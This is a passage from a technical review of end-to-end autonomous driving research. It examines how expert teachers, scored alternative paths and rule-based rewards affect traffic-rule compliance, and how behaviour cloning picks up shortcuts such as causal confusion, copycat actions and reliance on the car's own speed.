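r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right).
$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious event that ends the drive, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event has happened and 0 otherwise, $g_t$ is a single bonus for reaching the goal, and $H$ is the length of a drive, 110 steps. The six values $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, are grades for safety, compliance and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, the teacher can't make up for a poor grade with good ones. Five perfect grades and one of 0.2 give a product of 0.2, but an average of 0.87.

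For each recorded scene, the teacher drives on from the true state in the simulator, and its path becomes the target for the images taken at that moment. The camera network itself never runs in the simulator. The developer can also give the teacher different destinations in the same scene to get several demonstrations from one recording. The camera network proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of it, trained on the components of the NAVSIM score, picks one.

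On NAVSIM's original test, this network matched the human drivers' total. A version with 237,000 added *SimScale* scenes beat it:

| Driver | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| *DriveZero* | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| *DriveZero* with *SimScale* scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

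Almost all the points the humans lost were for progress, and they did better than the network on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. The network's lead therefore comes from making more progress. This total doesn't include lights or signs, but the hard test does count traffic lights. In its second stage, the teacher obeyed them 98.1% of the time and the network trained with *SimScale* scenes 98.4%, about the same as ordinary planners that imitate people. The results are good evidence that a network can learn to drive from an artificial teacher, but not that it learns to obey the rules better.

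*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its teacher without recorded traffic. Copies of one driving program controlled all the vehicles on real maps and learned from 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, which took 96 hours on 16 processors. The camera network trained from this teacher scored 95.5 on the original NAVSIM test and 59.4 on the hard one, where *DriveZero* with *SimScale* scenes scored 57.1.

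Xiong and colleagues' reward includes compliance with traffic rules, but it adds its terms together, so good progress can outweigh an offence. The weights vary at random from one simulated driver to the next, and the program receives them as an input. In principle, a developer could set them to produce a teacher that follows the law more strictly, though the main results do not test this. The results do show that faults pass from teacher to learner. On the original test, the teacher scored 93.2 for time to collision and the network that learned from it scored 92.2, both well below the 97.3 of *DriveZero* with *SimScale* scenes.

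### Rules the expert doesn't know

None of PDM-Lite's six steps checks for a no-right-turn sign. If its route turned right at one, the expert would presumably turn, and the network would be trained to copy a prohibited turn. Programmers have to supply each rule and exception themselves, choosing thresholds and interpreting vague wording as they would when writing a rule check. Any mistake then appears consistently in every recording. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this work, because somebody still has to put the rule into the reward. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a network trained this way can learn only from situations and manoeuvres that its teacher covers.

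Local driving customs are even harder to program. Xiong and colleagues' teacher scored 0.632 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles human driving, compared with 0.722 for recorded human driving. Its score is as good as those of the strongest learned traffic models, but the teacher had no demonstrations from which to learn how drivers in a particular city merge or give way.

One compromise is to use human driving inside a simulator. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in CARLA and filled them with traffic recorded by cameras on roadside poles. They graded the recorded paths partly on compliance with traffic rules, discarded the scenes with low grades, and had the simulated car repeat a real driver's path in each of 800 clips. These demonstrations include local habits and depend on what a driver could see. But the developer can't obtain a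 manoeuvre that no recorded driver made, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the simulated car does.

It is also uncertain how much of an expert's behaviour carries over to real streets. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA data to real recordings, they used only its labels for what the images contained and left out the expert's driving, because its style differed from the human drivers'. The labels alone raised their planner's score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM's original test and from 28.3 to 31.4 on the hard one. Tian and colleagues did train on their expert's paths and saw larger gains, but their scenes came from the same collection of real drives as the test. They also found that adding more simulated data could eventually make a network worse, as flaws in the rendered images accumulated.

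Simulated traffic is another source of error. The Xiaomi team found that letting the teacher control some of the surrounding cars made little difference on a benchmark where the surrounding cars follow a formula. The team still uses that version for real-world deployment, because cars that replay a recording or follow a formula don't respond as real drivers do.

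## What do scored alternatives and rule-based rewards add?

A demonstration shows one acceptable path, whether a person or a program drove it. It doesn't show which other paths would have been just as good, clumsy or illegal. Training by copying alone can penalise a stop half a metre short of the line as heavily as one half a metre past it. A developer can separate the two by adding a penalty of, for instance, 10 points for every metre past the line while the light is red. The overrun is then penalised 5 points more than the short stop, even though nobody has recorded an overrun.

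Waymo researchers did something similar in 2018 with ChauffeurNet, a model that planned from a top-down drawing of the scene. They shifted the car away from its recorded path to create examples of recovery and added penalties for hitting things or leaving the road. P-CSG, a 2023 model for the CARLA simulator, extended such penalties to traffic violations, including running red lights.

A penalty inside the loss has to change smoothly with the path, because training uses the penalty's slope to determine which way to adjust the weights. Hydra-MDP, a 2024 model from NVIDIA, avoided this requirement by using rule-based teachers, programs that scored a fixed list of candidate paths on collisions, lane discipline and other criteria. The network learned to predict those scores, so it could learn from a score that drops straight from 1 to 0 at the stop line, provided that the rules cover stop lines.

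### What the NAVSIM score leaves out

Many current methods train on the NAVSIM score or a close relative. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a test in which the model sees a scene once and commits to a four-second plan. A program then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In version 1, the score for a scene is

$$
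\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.
$$

- $NC$ (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ (ego progress) measures distance along the route, on a scale from 0 to 1.
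- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 seconds of a collision at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- $C$ (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers multiply the score by 100 when they publish results. The formula has no term for traffic lights, signs or speed limits, so a plan that runs a red light without hitting anything loses no points for it. Whether that plan can outscore one that stops depends on how the program calculates progress.

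*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as the distance the plan covers divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner, could safely cover in the same scene, with the result capped at 1. PDM-Closed nearly always stops at red lights, so the reference distance there is usually the distance to the stop line.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres before a red light, with no other traffic. If PDM-Closed would stop at the line, the scores are:

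| Plan | Distance | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops smoothly at the line | 20 m | 1.0 | 1 | 100 |
| Stops smoothly 4 m before the line | 16 m | 0.8 | 1 | 91.7 |
| Stops at the line after braking harshly | 20 m | 1.0 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Drives through the red light | 40 m | 1.0 (capped) | 1 | 100 |

Running the light scores the same as a perfect stop and higher than an imperfect one. In the rare scene where PDM-Closed runs the light, the reference distance becomes 40 metres, and the perfect stop's score falls to 79.2. If the car is already so close to the line that the reference distance is under 5 metres, the program ignores low progress, so waiting scores the same as running the light.

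Speeding works the same way. PDM-Closed uses target speeds up to the limit, so on an open 50 km/h street the reference distance is about 56 metres. A plan to drive at 60 km/h scores 100, the same as a plan to drive at 50, while a lawful plan to drive at 45 km/h scores 95.8.

Dauner and colleagues tried to include traffic lights but left them out because nuPlan, the source of the recordings, fills in missing light colours by a procedure that often made it look as if the human driver had run a red light. They also built checks for speeding and for driving against oncoming traffic, but left both out of the total because of technical problems or because they made little difference. According to Wang and colleagues, version 2 adds traffic lights and driving direction as two more multipliers.

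*NAVSIM* drops scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading, including many in which the car is standing still. This makes the benchmark harder, but it probably also removes most waits at red lights.

### Variants of a recorded path

Rao and colleagues use the version 1 score to create extra training targets. Their method, DriveSTA, works through each recorded scene as follows:

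1. It takes the recorded path, stored as eight positions half a second apart, and picks an offset for its end point. At first the offset can be up to 8 metres forward, 5 metres back or 3 metres to either side.
2. It bends the path smoothly so that it starts as recorded and ends at the new point.
3. It simulates a car following the new path among the recorded traffic and calculates the score.
4. It repeats this about 3,000 times, or up to 32,768 times if it finds too few good paths. Three quarters of the attempts stay close to offsets that have already scored well.
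5. It keeps up to 32 paths as targets to copy. Each must score at least 95, pass further checks and differ from the others by at least 25 centimetres on average.
6. It also stores 3,072 paths from across the range of scores, failures included, to train the part of the model that rates paths.

The bending in step 2 follows the formula

$$
x_t(u)=e_t+b(r_t)\,u,\qquad b(r)=6r^5-15r^4+10r^3,\qquad r_t=\frac{t-1}{7},
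$$

where $e_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$, $u$ is the offset, and $b$ rises gradually from 0 at the first step to 1 at the eighth.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where the car is 20 metres before the red light, the recorded driver stopped half a metre short of the line. With a forward offset of 2 metres, the new path is 0.7 metres ahead of the driver after two seconds and ends 1.5 metres past the line. This unlawful path scores 100, while the driver's own path scores 99.0 because it covers 19.5 of the 20 reference metres.

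The further checks in step 5 would not catch this. They cover collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort, driving direction and whether a real car could follow the path, but not traffic lights. Their only speed limit is 25 metres per second (90 km/h). DriveSTA could therefore add an overrun to the training set as an example to copy, alongside a recording of a driver who stopped correctly.

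The missing checks don't seem to have done much harm. On version 2 of the ordinary NAVSIM test, which does check traffic lights, two DriveSTA models obeyed them in 99.7% and 99.6% of scenes, compared with 99.7% to 99.9% for the other planners. This may be because the recorded path remains a target, with four times the weight of the alternatives. Even so, a developer who wants to teach rules should add the missing checks before generating millions of targets.

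#### How the model uses the alternatives

DriveSTA's network proposes 64 paths for each scene. Training moves the proposal closest to the recorded path even closer to that path, and moves other proposals toward up to eight of the alternatives. Each of these alternatives has its own proposal, so the network doesn't average them into a path that nobody would choose.

A separate scorer learns to predict the parts of the NAVSIM score for all 64 proposals and for 64 stored paths, eight of which normally have a score of zero. In a second stage, a diffusion model learns to adjust each proposal toward good alternatives nearby. The scorer then rates the adjusted paths, and the car takes the highest-rated one.

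The search produced 2.61 million targets for 95,998 scenes. In 55% of those scenes, at least one alternative outscored the human driver. As in the *DriveZero* comparison, lower-scoring drivers lost points almost entirely for making less progress, so outscoring the human mostly means getting further in four seconds. Rewarding progress is often reasonable, but it also penalizes a driver who hangs back near a school.

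DriveSTA scored 95.1 on version 1 of the ordinary test, compared with 94.8 for *DriveZero*, which used about the same amount of data. With simulated scenes added, DriveSTA scored 95.6. To isolate the effect of the alternatives, Rao and colleagues trained first-stage models with and without them as targets. The score was 94.4 with the alternatives and 93.8 without them.

Replaying the stored paths, including failures, lowered the score by 0.1. Rao and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best evaluation from each run, so a difference this small means little. Still, these results don't show that replaying bad paths helps. The network's own proposals already include many failures for the scorer to learn from, which may be enough.

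Choosing among the proposals is now a bigger problem than producing them. The best of the 64 proposals averaged 99.8, about five points more than the one the scorer picked. A rule could improve the choice even if no demonstration illustrates it, because a scorer that has learned to rate running a red light at zero would not pick a proposal that does so.

Without the simulated scenes, DriveSTA scored 44.0 out of 100 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic streets, against 39.4 for *DriveZero*. This suggests the gains carry over to continuous driving, but HUGSIM's score omits traffic lights as well.

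Altering a recorded path can produce a wider berth or an earlier stop but seldom a different manoeuvre, and the recorded traffic doesn't react when the car does something new. Rao and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Learning from scores alone

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, dropped the recorded path as a target altogether. Their model, ZTRS, learns from real camera images and rule-based scores:

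1. A program groups the drives in nuPlan into 16,384 typical four-second paths. This list stays the same for every scene.
2. For each of about 103,000 training scenes, the program scores every path on the list, which comes to roughly 1.7 billion scores. It does this once and reuses the results.
3. The network looks at the image and assigns each path a probability.
4. Training raises the probability of paths that score above the average for the scene and lowers the others.
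5. On the road, the car takes the path with the best combination of probability and predicted score.

"Zero human demonstration" therefore means that the network never learns which path the driver took in a given scene. The paths on the list still come from human driving, so the list is unlikely to include a manoeuvre that no driver in nuPlan made.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow when good actions are rare, because it tries only a few at a time. ZTRS uses the whole list at every step. The direction in which training moves the weights is

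$$
g=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s),
$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the list of paths, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gives path $a$ in scene $s$, and $\Psi(s,a)$ is the score of that path, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

For example, a list for a red light might contain only three paths: a good stop with a score of 0.9, a stop well short of the line with 0.8, and a drive through the light with 0. After rescaling, these scores become about +0.8, +0.6 and −1.4. If the three paths start out equally likely, training makes both stops more likely and driving through the light much less likely. A demonstration would have shown only the good stop, without indicating that the short stop was nearly as good.

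Driving through the light scores zero here because ZTRS trains on version 2 of the NAVSIM score. When evaluating a planner, that version excuses any violation the human driver also committed. Li and colleagues turned this exemption off for training, so the network is penalised for a violation even if the recorded driver committed it too. The drawback is that lawful paths now get the full penalty when a light is wrongly labelled.

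Li and colleagues compared ZTRS with GTRS-Dense, a model with a similar design that also learns from human paths:

| Measure | GTRS-Dense | ZTRS |
|---|---|---|
| Hard NAVSIM test, total score | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| Traffic lights, first stage | 99.3% | 100% |
| Traffic lights, second stage | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Progress, first stage | 72.8 | 66.7 |
| Progress, second stage | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| HUGSIM closed-loop score | 28.2 | 32.9 |

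The paper's text gives ZTRS a HUGSIM score of 28.9, while its table gives 32.9, but both are higher than GTRS-Dense's score. The evidence on traffic lights is weak. The first stage has only 244 scenes, so the 0.7-point gain represents about two scenes, and with a larger image network the second-stage figure fell from 99.0% to 98.7%. ZTRS also made less progress, so some of its safety may come from driving more cautiously.

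On ordinary scenes, a version of the model that imitated the recorded human drivers still did slightly better than ZTRS, scoring 86.2 to its 85.3. A version that imitated only the highest-scoring path in each scene scored only 76.7. Many paths score almost equally well, so the top one can jump from side to side between similar scenes, and this made the network's successive plans very inconsistent. Training on the scores of all the paths, with a deduction for plans that clash with the previous one, largely fixed the problem.

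The mix of rewards also affects driving style. With only the safety and rule terms, the model scored 72.0 and made little progress. A reward that only penalizes violations tends to produce overly cautious driving, because a car that barely moves seldom breaks a rule. Adding a reward for progress raised the score to 82.4, and then adding one for comfort raised it to 85.3.

ZTRS sometimes plans a path that doesn't follow its route instruction, a fault it shares with other models that choose a path from a list. Li and colleagues also include a few pictures of the model standing still at stop signs, which they present as caution. But its reward has no term for stop signs, so the pictures are weak evidence that it has learned what a stop sign requires.

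### Rewards from the Highway Code

Planners already obey the rules in the NAVSIM score almost all the time. Dagda and colleagues chose rules that their model was breaking, which makes the effect of a reward easier to see. They wrote checks for three parts of the UK Highway Code and used them to train a small vision-language-action model. The model takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and similar measurements, and a route instruction, and outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1.

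The model first learned by copying a driving program in CARLA that followed its route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The program supplied about 20,000 images with the matching controls. The model also learned to write a short explanation of each action.

For the rule checks, a second vision-language model turned each image into true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the road is wet", "visibility is poor" or "a pedestrian is crossing". A logic program then combined the predicates with the car's measurements to apply three rules.

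To apply Rule 125, on safe speed, the program calculates separate speed thresholds for the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility. The car must not exceed the lowest.

For Rule 126, on following distance, the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. With a basic distance of 23 metres, a factor of 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for poor visibility, the required gap is 46 metres. Multiplying by both factors would give 69. The researchers chose this calculation themselves, because the Highway Code doesn't specify one.

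**Rule H (yielding)** requires the car to start slowing for pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road it is turning into or out of. It must also start slowing for pedestrians at zebra crossings, pedestrians and cyclists at parallel crossings, and pedestrians at a light-controlled crossing when the car's light is red. The check tests whether the car starts braking, so a car could pass it and still fail to give way.

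#### The reward

During reward training, the model generated four slightly different actions for each image. A simple motion formula predicted where each would take the car a moment later, and the program applied whichever rules were relevant. The reward was

$$
R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2,
$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant rules, $s_r$ is +1 if the action satisfies rule $r$ and −1 if it violates it, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules satisfied, $a$ is the action and $a^*$ is what the demonstrator did.

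Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing, the speed and yielding rules apply, and the demonstrator kept the throttle at 0.5. Copying the demonstrator passes the speed check but fails the yielding check, for a reward of 0.025. Releasing the throttle passes both checks for 1.05, minus 0.25 for departing from the demonstration, which leaves 0.80, so yielding earns the higher reward even though the demonstrator did not yield.

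Correcting a violation wouldn't always outweigh the penalty for changing the throttle. The formula averages over the relevant rules, so each rule counts for less when more apply. With three relevant rules, correcting one violation is worth 0.68, and the penalty for a throttle change of more than about 0.83 would be larger.

Dagda and colleagues compared three ways of turning these rewards into weight updates, called GRPO, GDPO and Dr. GRPO. All three favour actions that did better than the other candidates for the same image. GRPO and GDPO also rescale the differences and discourage the model from moving far from its starting point, while Dr. GRPO does neither.

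#### What changed

The test used about 3,600 other images from CARLA, chosen so that each rule applied often enough to measure. Rule scores run from −1, for failing every relevant check, to +1, for passing every one.

| Measure | Copying only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks passed | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Yielding score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
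| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average throttle error | 47% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The first column shows that a high total can hide specific failures. The copying model passed 92.9% of all checks but none of the yielding checks, so yielding made up at most about 7% of the total. It also passed every speed check on wet roads but only 43.6% of those on icy ones. Reward training raised the speed pass rate on icy roads to 100%, and with Dr. GRPO the pass rate for yielding also reached 100%. Following distance improved only slightly, perhaps because it depends on what the car in front does next.

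### Did the reward teach the rules?

The same checks produced both the training reward and the test score. If the second vision-language model misses a pedestrian, the program doesn't apply the yielding rule, so the driving model isn't penalized for driving on, either in training or in the test. A result of 100% therefore means that the driving model satisfied the program's version of the rule in the scenes where the program applied it.

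Dagda and colleagues describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather and don't mention ice, so the vision-language model may have labelled some wet roads as icy. If it did, the driving model learned to slow down for whatever led to the wrong labels. A second set of checks could use CARLA's own record of pedestrians and weather instead of the vision-language model's labels.

The test of copying may also have been unfair. The demonstrator reacted to red lights and to obstacles in its way, but nothing in its description suggests that it slowed for people waiting at the kerb. If it didn't, accurate copying should produce the 0% score for yielding, and a better demonstrator might have fixed this without any reward. Dagda and colleagues attribute the failures on ice to demonstrations that didn't always follow the rules, but they don't report how the demonstrator itself scored on the checks.

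The copying model copied inaccurately, with an average throttle error of 47%. Reward training ran for 15 more passes through the data and included a penalty for departing from the demonstrations, and the error fell to 19%. Some of the improvement in rule-following could come from this extra training in copying. To test this, Dagda and colleagues would need to train a model for just as long on the copying penalty alone.

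They did retrain the Dr. GRPO version with one rule at a time missing from the reward:

| Rules in the reward | Yielding violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. Their results for following distance fit this conclusion, but leaving out the speed rule harmed yielding almost as much as leaving out the yielding rule itself. This may be because the speed threshold also falls when pedestrians are near, so the two rules reward some of the same braking.

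The 6.1% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it refers only to images where the car had to yield, the model learned to yield 94% of the time with no reward for yielding. If it refers to all the test images, it could include nearly every image where the car had to yield, in which case the reward would have been essential.

The best version, Dr. GRPO, also braked more. When driving straight, it braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4% instead of about 10%. Since the model outputs only throttle and steering, "braking" presumably means too little throttle to hold the car's speed. The yielding rule requires more braking, but none of the three checks counts needless braking as a mistake, and the reward has no term for progress or comfort. The copying penalty does discourage needless braking, and Dr. GRPO had the lowest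 throttle error, so the model wasn't just stopping everywhere. A count of needless slowdowns, like the false stops at green lights that Sudhakar and colleagues reported, would show whether the extra braking was needed.

The evaluation was also offline, so the model predicted five steps of control for each scene but never drove. In a closed-loop test, it would have to keep slowing until the pedestrian had crossed and then set off again, but the current reward covers only the first moment of this manoeuvre.

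## Why can a model trained on lawful driving learn the wrong thing?

A network can copy the faults of a programmed expert. It can also learn a bad habit from faultless demonstrations, because behaviour cloning favours any cue that predicts the driver's action, even one the driver wasn't responding to.

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn from the same careful driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recordings well, but on the road only the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The network with the visible dashboard has learned to brake when the lamp is on, but the lamp stays off until the car brakes.

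The same thing can happen at a traffic light. Suppose the driver sees a red light in the distance, keeps rolling for three seconds and then brakes for four. The light is red for all seven seconds, so the brake lamp, which is on almost exactly when the driver is braking, predicts braking much better than the light's colour does.

In the recordings, the red light causes both the lit lamp and the next moment of braking, so the lamp predicts braking without causing it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem. In the notation of causal inference,

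$$
P(\text{brake}\mid\text{lamp on})\;\neq\;P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{lamp on})).
$$

Behaviour cloning learns the left side, which is how often the recorded driver brakes when the lamp is on (nearly always). The right side is how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the lamp on by hand, which is no more often than usual.

Testing on recordings kept out of training does not reveal the fault, because the model can rely on the lamp in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the past positions did better at predicting recordings kept out of training (0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and needed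 more than twice as many interventions.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs hidden. They then tested it with different combinations and kept the combination that earned the highest reward. In simple control tasks, this found the right inputs after tens of trial runs, and in two of three Atari games it removed the harm done by the misleading cue. But the method needs trial runs, which are risky in a real car. It also needs inputs that separate into meaningful parts, and camera images don't readily separate that way.

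### Copying the last action

Two successive camera frames show that a car is slowing down, so a model can detect the car's braking without seeing a dashboard lamp. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is correct at every moment except when the driver sets off.

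Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten readings a second. A network that repeats the last action is correct on 299 of the 300 readings, failing only when the driver pulls away. A network that responds to the light but misreads it 1% of the time is correct on about 297. Training therefore favors the first network, even though it would never leave the junction, because when it drives, the last action is its own braking.

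More data of the same kind does not stop the model from learning the wrong thing, because the share of moments when the driver's action changes stays the same. A developer would need data with a larger share of those moments.

Wen and colleagues tested whether six simulated robots, which learned from two successive readings of their joint positions, were copying their own earlier actions. They trained a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. A robot that copies itself should be easier to predict than the expert it learned from, and all six were, with prediction errors about three to nearly forty times lower. Some robots trained to imitate a running expert never started to move.

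Their remedy uses two networks with opposing goals. An encoder $E$ turns the recent readings into a summary $e_t$, from which a decoder $F$ predicts the next action $a_t$. An adversary $D$ tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the same summary. Leaving out a term that limits how much information the summary can hold, training solves

$$
\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathcal L\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal L\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big),
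$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets how much the adversary counts. The adversary also receives the correct next action. The encoder therefore gains nothing by hiding information about the past that the next action already reveals, and removes only the rest.

The method raised a walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, but the expert's was 2,428. For a hopping robot, a version without the information limit had about ten times the error of plain cloning when predicting recorded actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with image inputs, so the method is not ready for camera-based cars.

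### Stopping and not restarting

A model can also learn to copy the car's current motion without any record of the past. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on a single camera image, the car's current speed and a route command. The demonstrator was a program in the CARLA simulator that always obeyed the traffic rules. In its recordings, a stopped car almost always stayed stopped the next moment, usually because it was waiting at a light. The network learned to link low speed with not pressing the throttle. It stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

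Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the networks trained on 10 hours had the best overall results. They suggest that the additional hours contained too few new situations compared with ordinary driving.

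To reduce the problem, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or a traffic light's state, instead of relying on the speed input. The table shows the share of trips completed within the time limit and without a serious collision.

| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
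|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

Some cars still failed to restart, and Codevilla and colleagues call the method "not a final solution". Chance also has a large effect on how a network drives. Two of their networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, but one hit other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. A developer should therefore train several networks on the same data before blaming the data for a car that won't restart.

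### Steering straight at the route point

Many CARLA models receive their route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked why such models rarely got lost even though nobody had taught them to recover from steering errors. They trained one version of the TransFuser model with target points and another with commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its route on average and never left it, while the other completed 56%.

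Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane. The model planned a path straight toward the nearest target point, which brought it back to the lane centre. It had learned this because the demonstrator's path always passed through the points. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, the model sometimes cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane, which no demonstration had shown.

In one of these cases, part of the network recognised the road well, but an averaging step discarded the information about where things were before the planner could use it. Replacing that step with a transformer decoder, which keeps this information, raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects, from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Jaeger and colleagues also recorded images from a second camera, which they shifted and rotated at random, and corrected the target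 path to match. Adding these recovery examples cut the collisions to 0.10 per kilometre, while route completion stayed about the same at 90%.

This remedy combines better data with a better network, and the order of these changes matters. The original network, which used route commands, did not improve in route completion when it was trained on the same kind of shifted images.

### Planning from speed alone

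The next example shows how a benchmark can hide a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that had no cameras at all. It received only the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and route command. On the nuScenes dataset, it did about as well as leading camera-based planners:

| Planner | Average path error | Collision rate | Plans crossing the road edge |
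|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.6% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.9% |
| VAD, with cameras and car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| UniAD, with cameras and car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.6% |

A network without cameras cannot detect a red light, yet the usual measures barely penalise it. This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is often correct. The planners with cameras do score better on the measure that Li and colleagues added, shown in the last column.

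VAD also relied little on its cameras. When Li and colleagues replaced all its images with blank ones, it could no longer detect objects, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Telling it that the car was moving at half its true speed raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank-image result is better evidence of a shortcut, because a car actually going half as fast should plan a shorter path.

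Li and colleagues also trained a planner that did not receive the car's motion as input. Teaching it to recognise the road layout as well raised its path error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres but reduced the share of plans crossing the road edge from 4.3% to 2.6%. A team that compared only path error would have chosen the version whose plans crossed the road edge more often.

### Do newer models still do this?

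Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that driving models can learn to plan with little reliance on camera images, especially when controlling speed. *More Than Meets the Eye?* tested a vision-language driving model by cropping its images and adding noise to them, or by replacing the scene with a contradictory one. The researchers also trained a version without images. They concluded that the model's planning was "effectively visually inert".

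*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* tests a more recent model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers removed one input at a time from 120 clips of moderate-speed driving on curving roads and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned speed about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds of pedestrians, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

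The difference between steering and speed matters for traffic rules because stopping at a red light or stop sign mainly involves controlling speed. But a planner needs the car's current speed, so some of the change after removing the car's recent motion is legitimate. Changing only the colour of the light would be a more direct test of whether the planner responds to it.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, which receives a front-camera image and a text description of the last three seconds of motion. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, blurred it or scrambled its layout, in an open-loop test and in a closed-loop simulator. Some of these changes had little effect, while others significantly affected safety, and how much the model appeared to depend on its camera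 differed between the two kinds of test. An open-loop test with blank images therefore can't establish that a model would drive equally well without cameras.

Developers don't always test for copying this carefully. *2nd Place Solution for CVPR2024 E2E Challenge* (2025) describes a model that receives one camera image and the car's past motion. Its developers looked at a few selected pictures of its plans at traffic lights, stop signs and toll booths, and were satisfied that it wasn't merely continuing its past motion. These are the right situations to check, but a few selected pictures can't show how often the model fails.

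### Labels that contain the future

In the previous examples, the misleading cue is in the input. It can also be in the target, because the path the driver then took can reflect events that happened after the camera took the picture.

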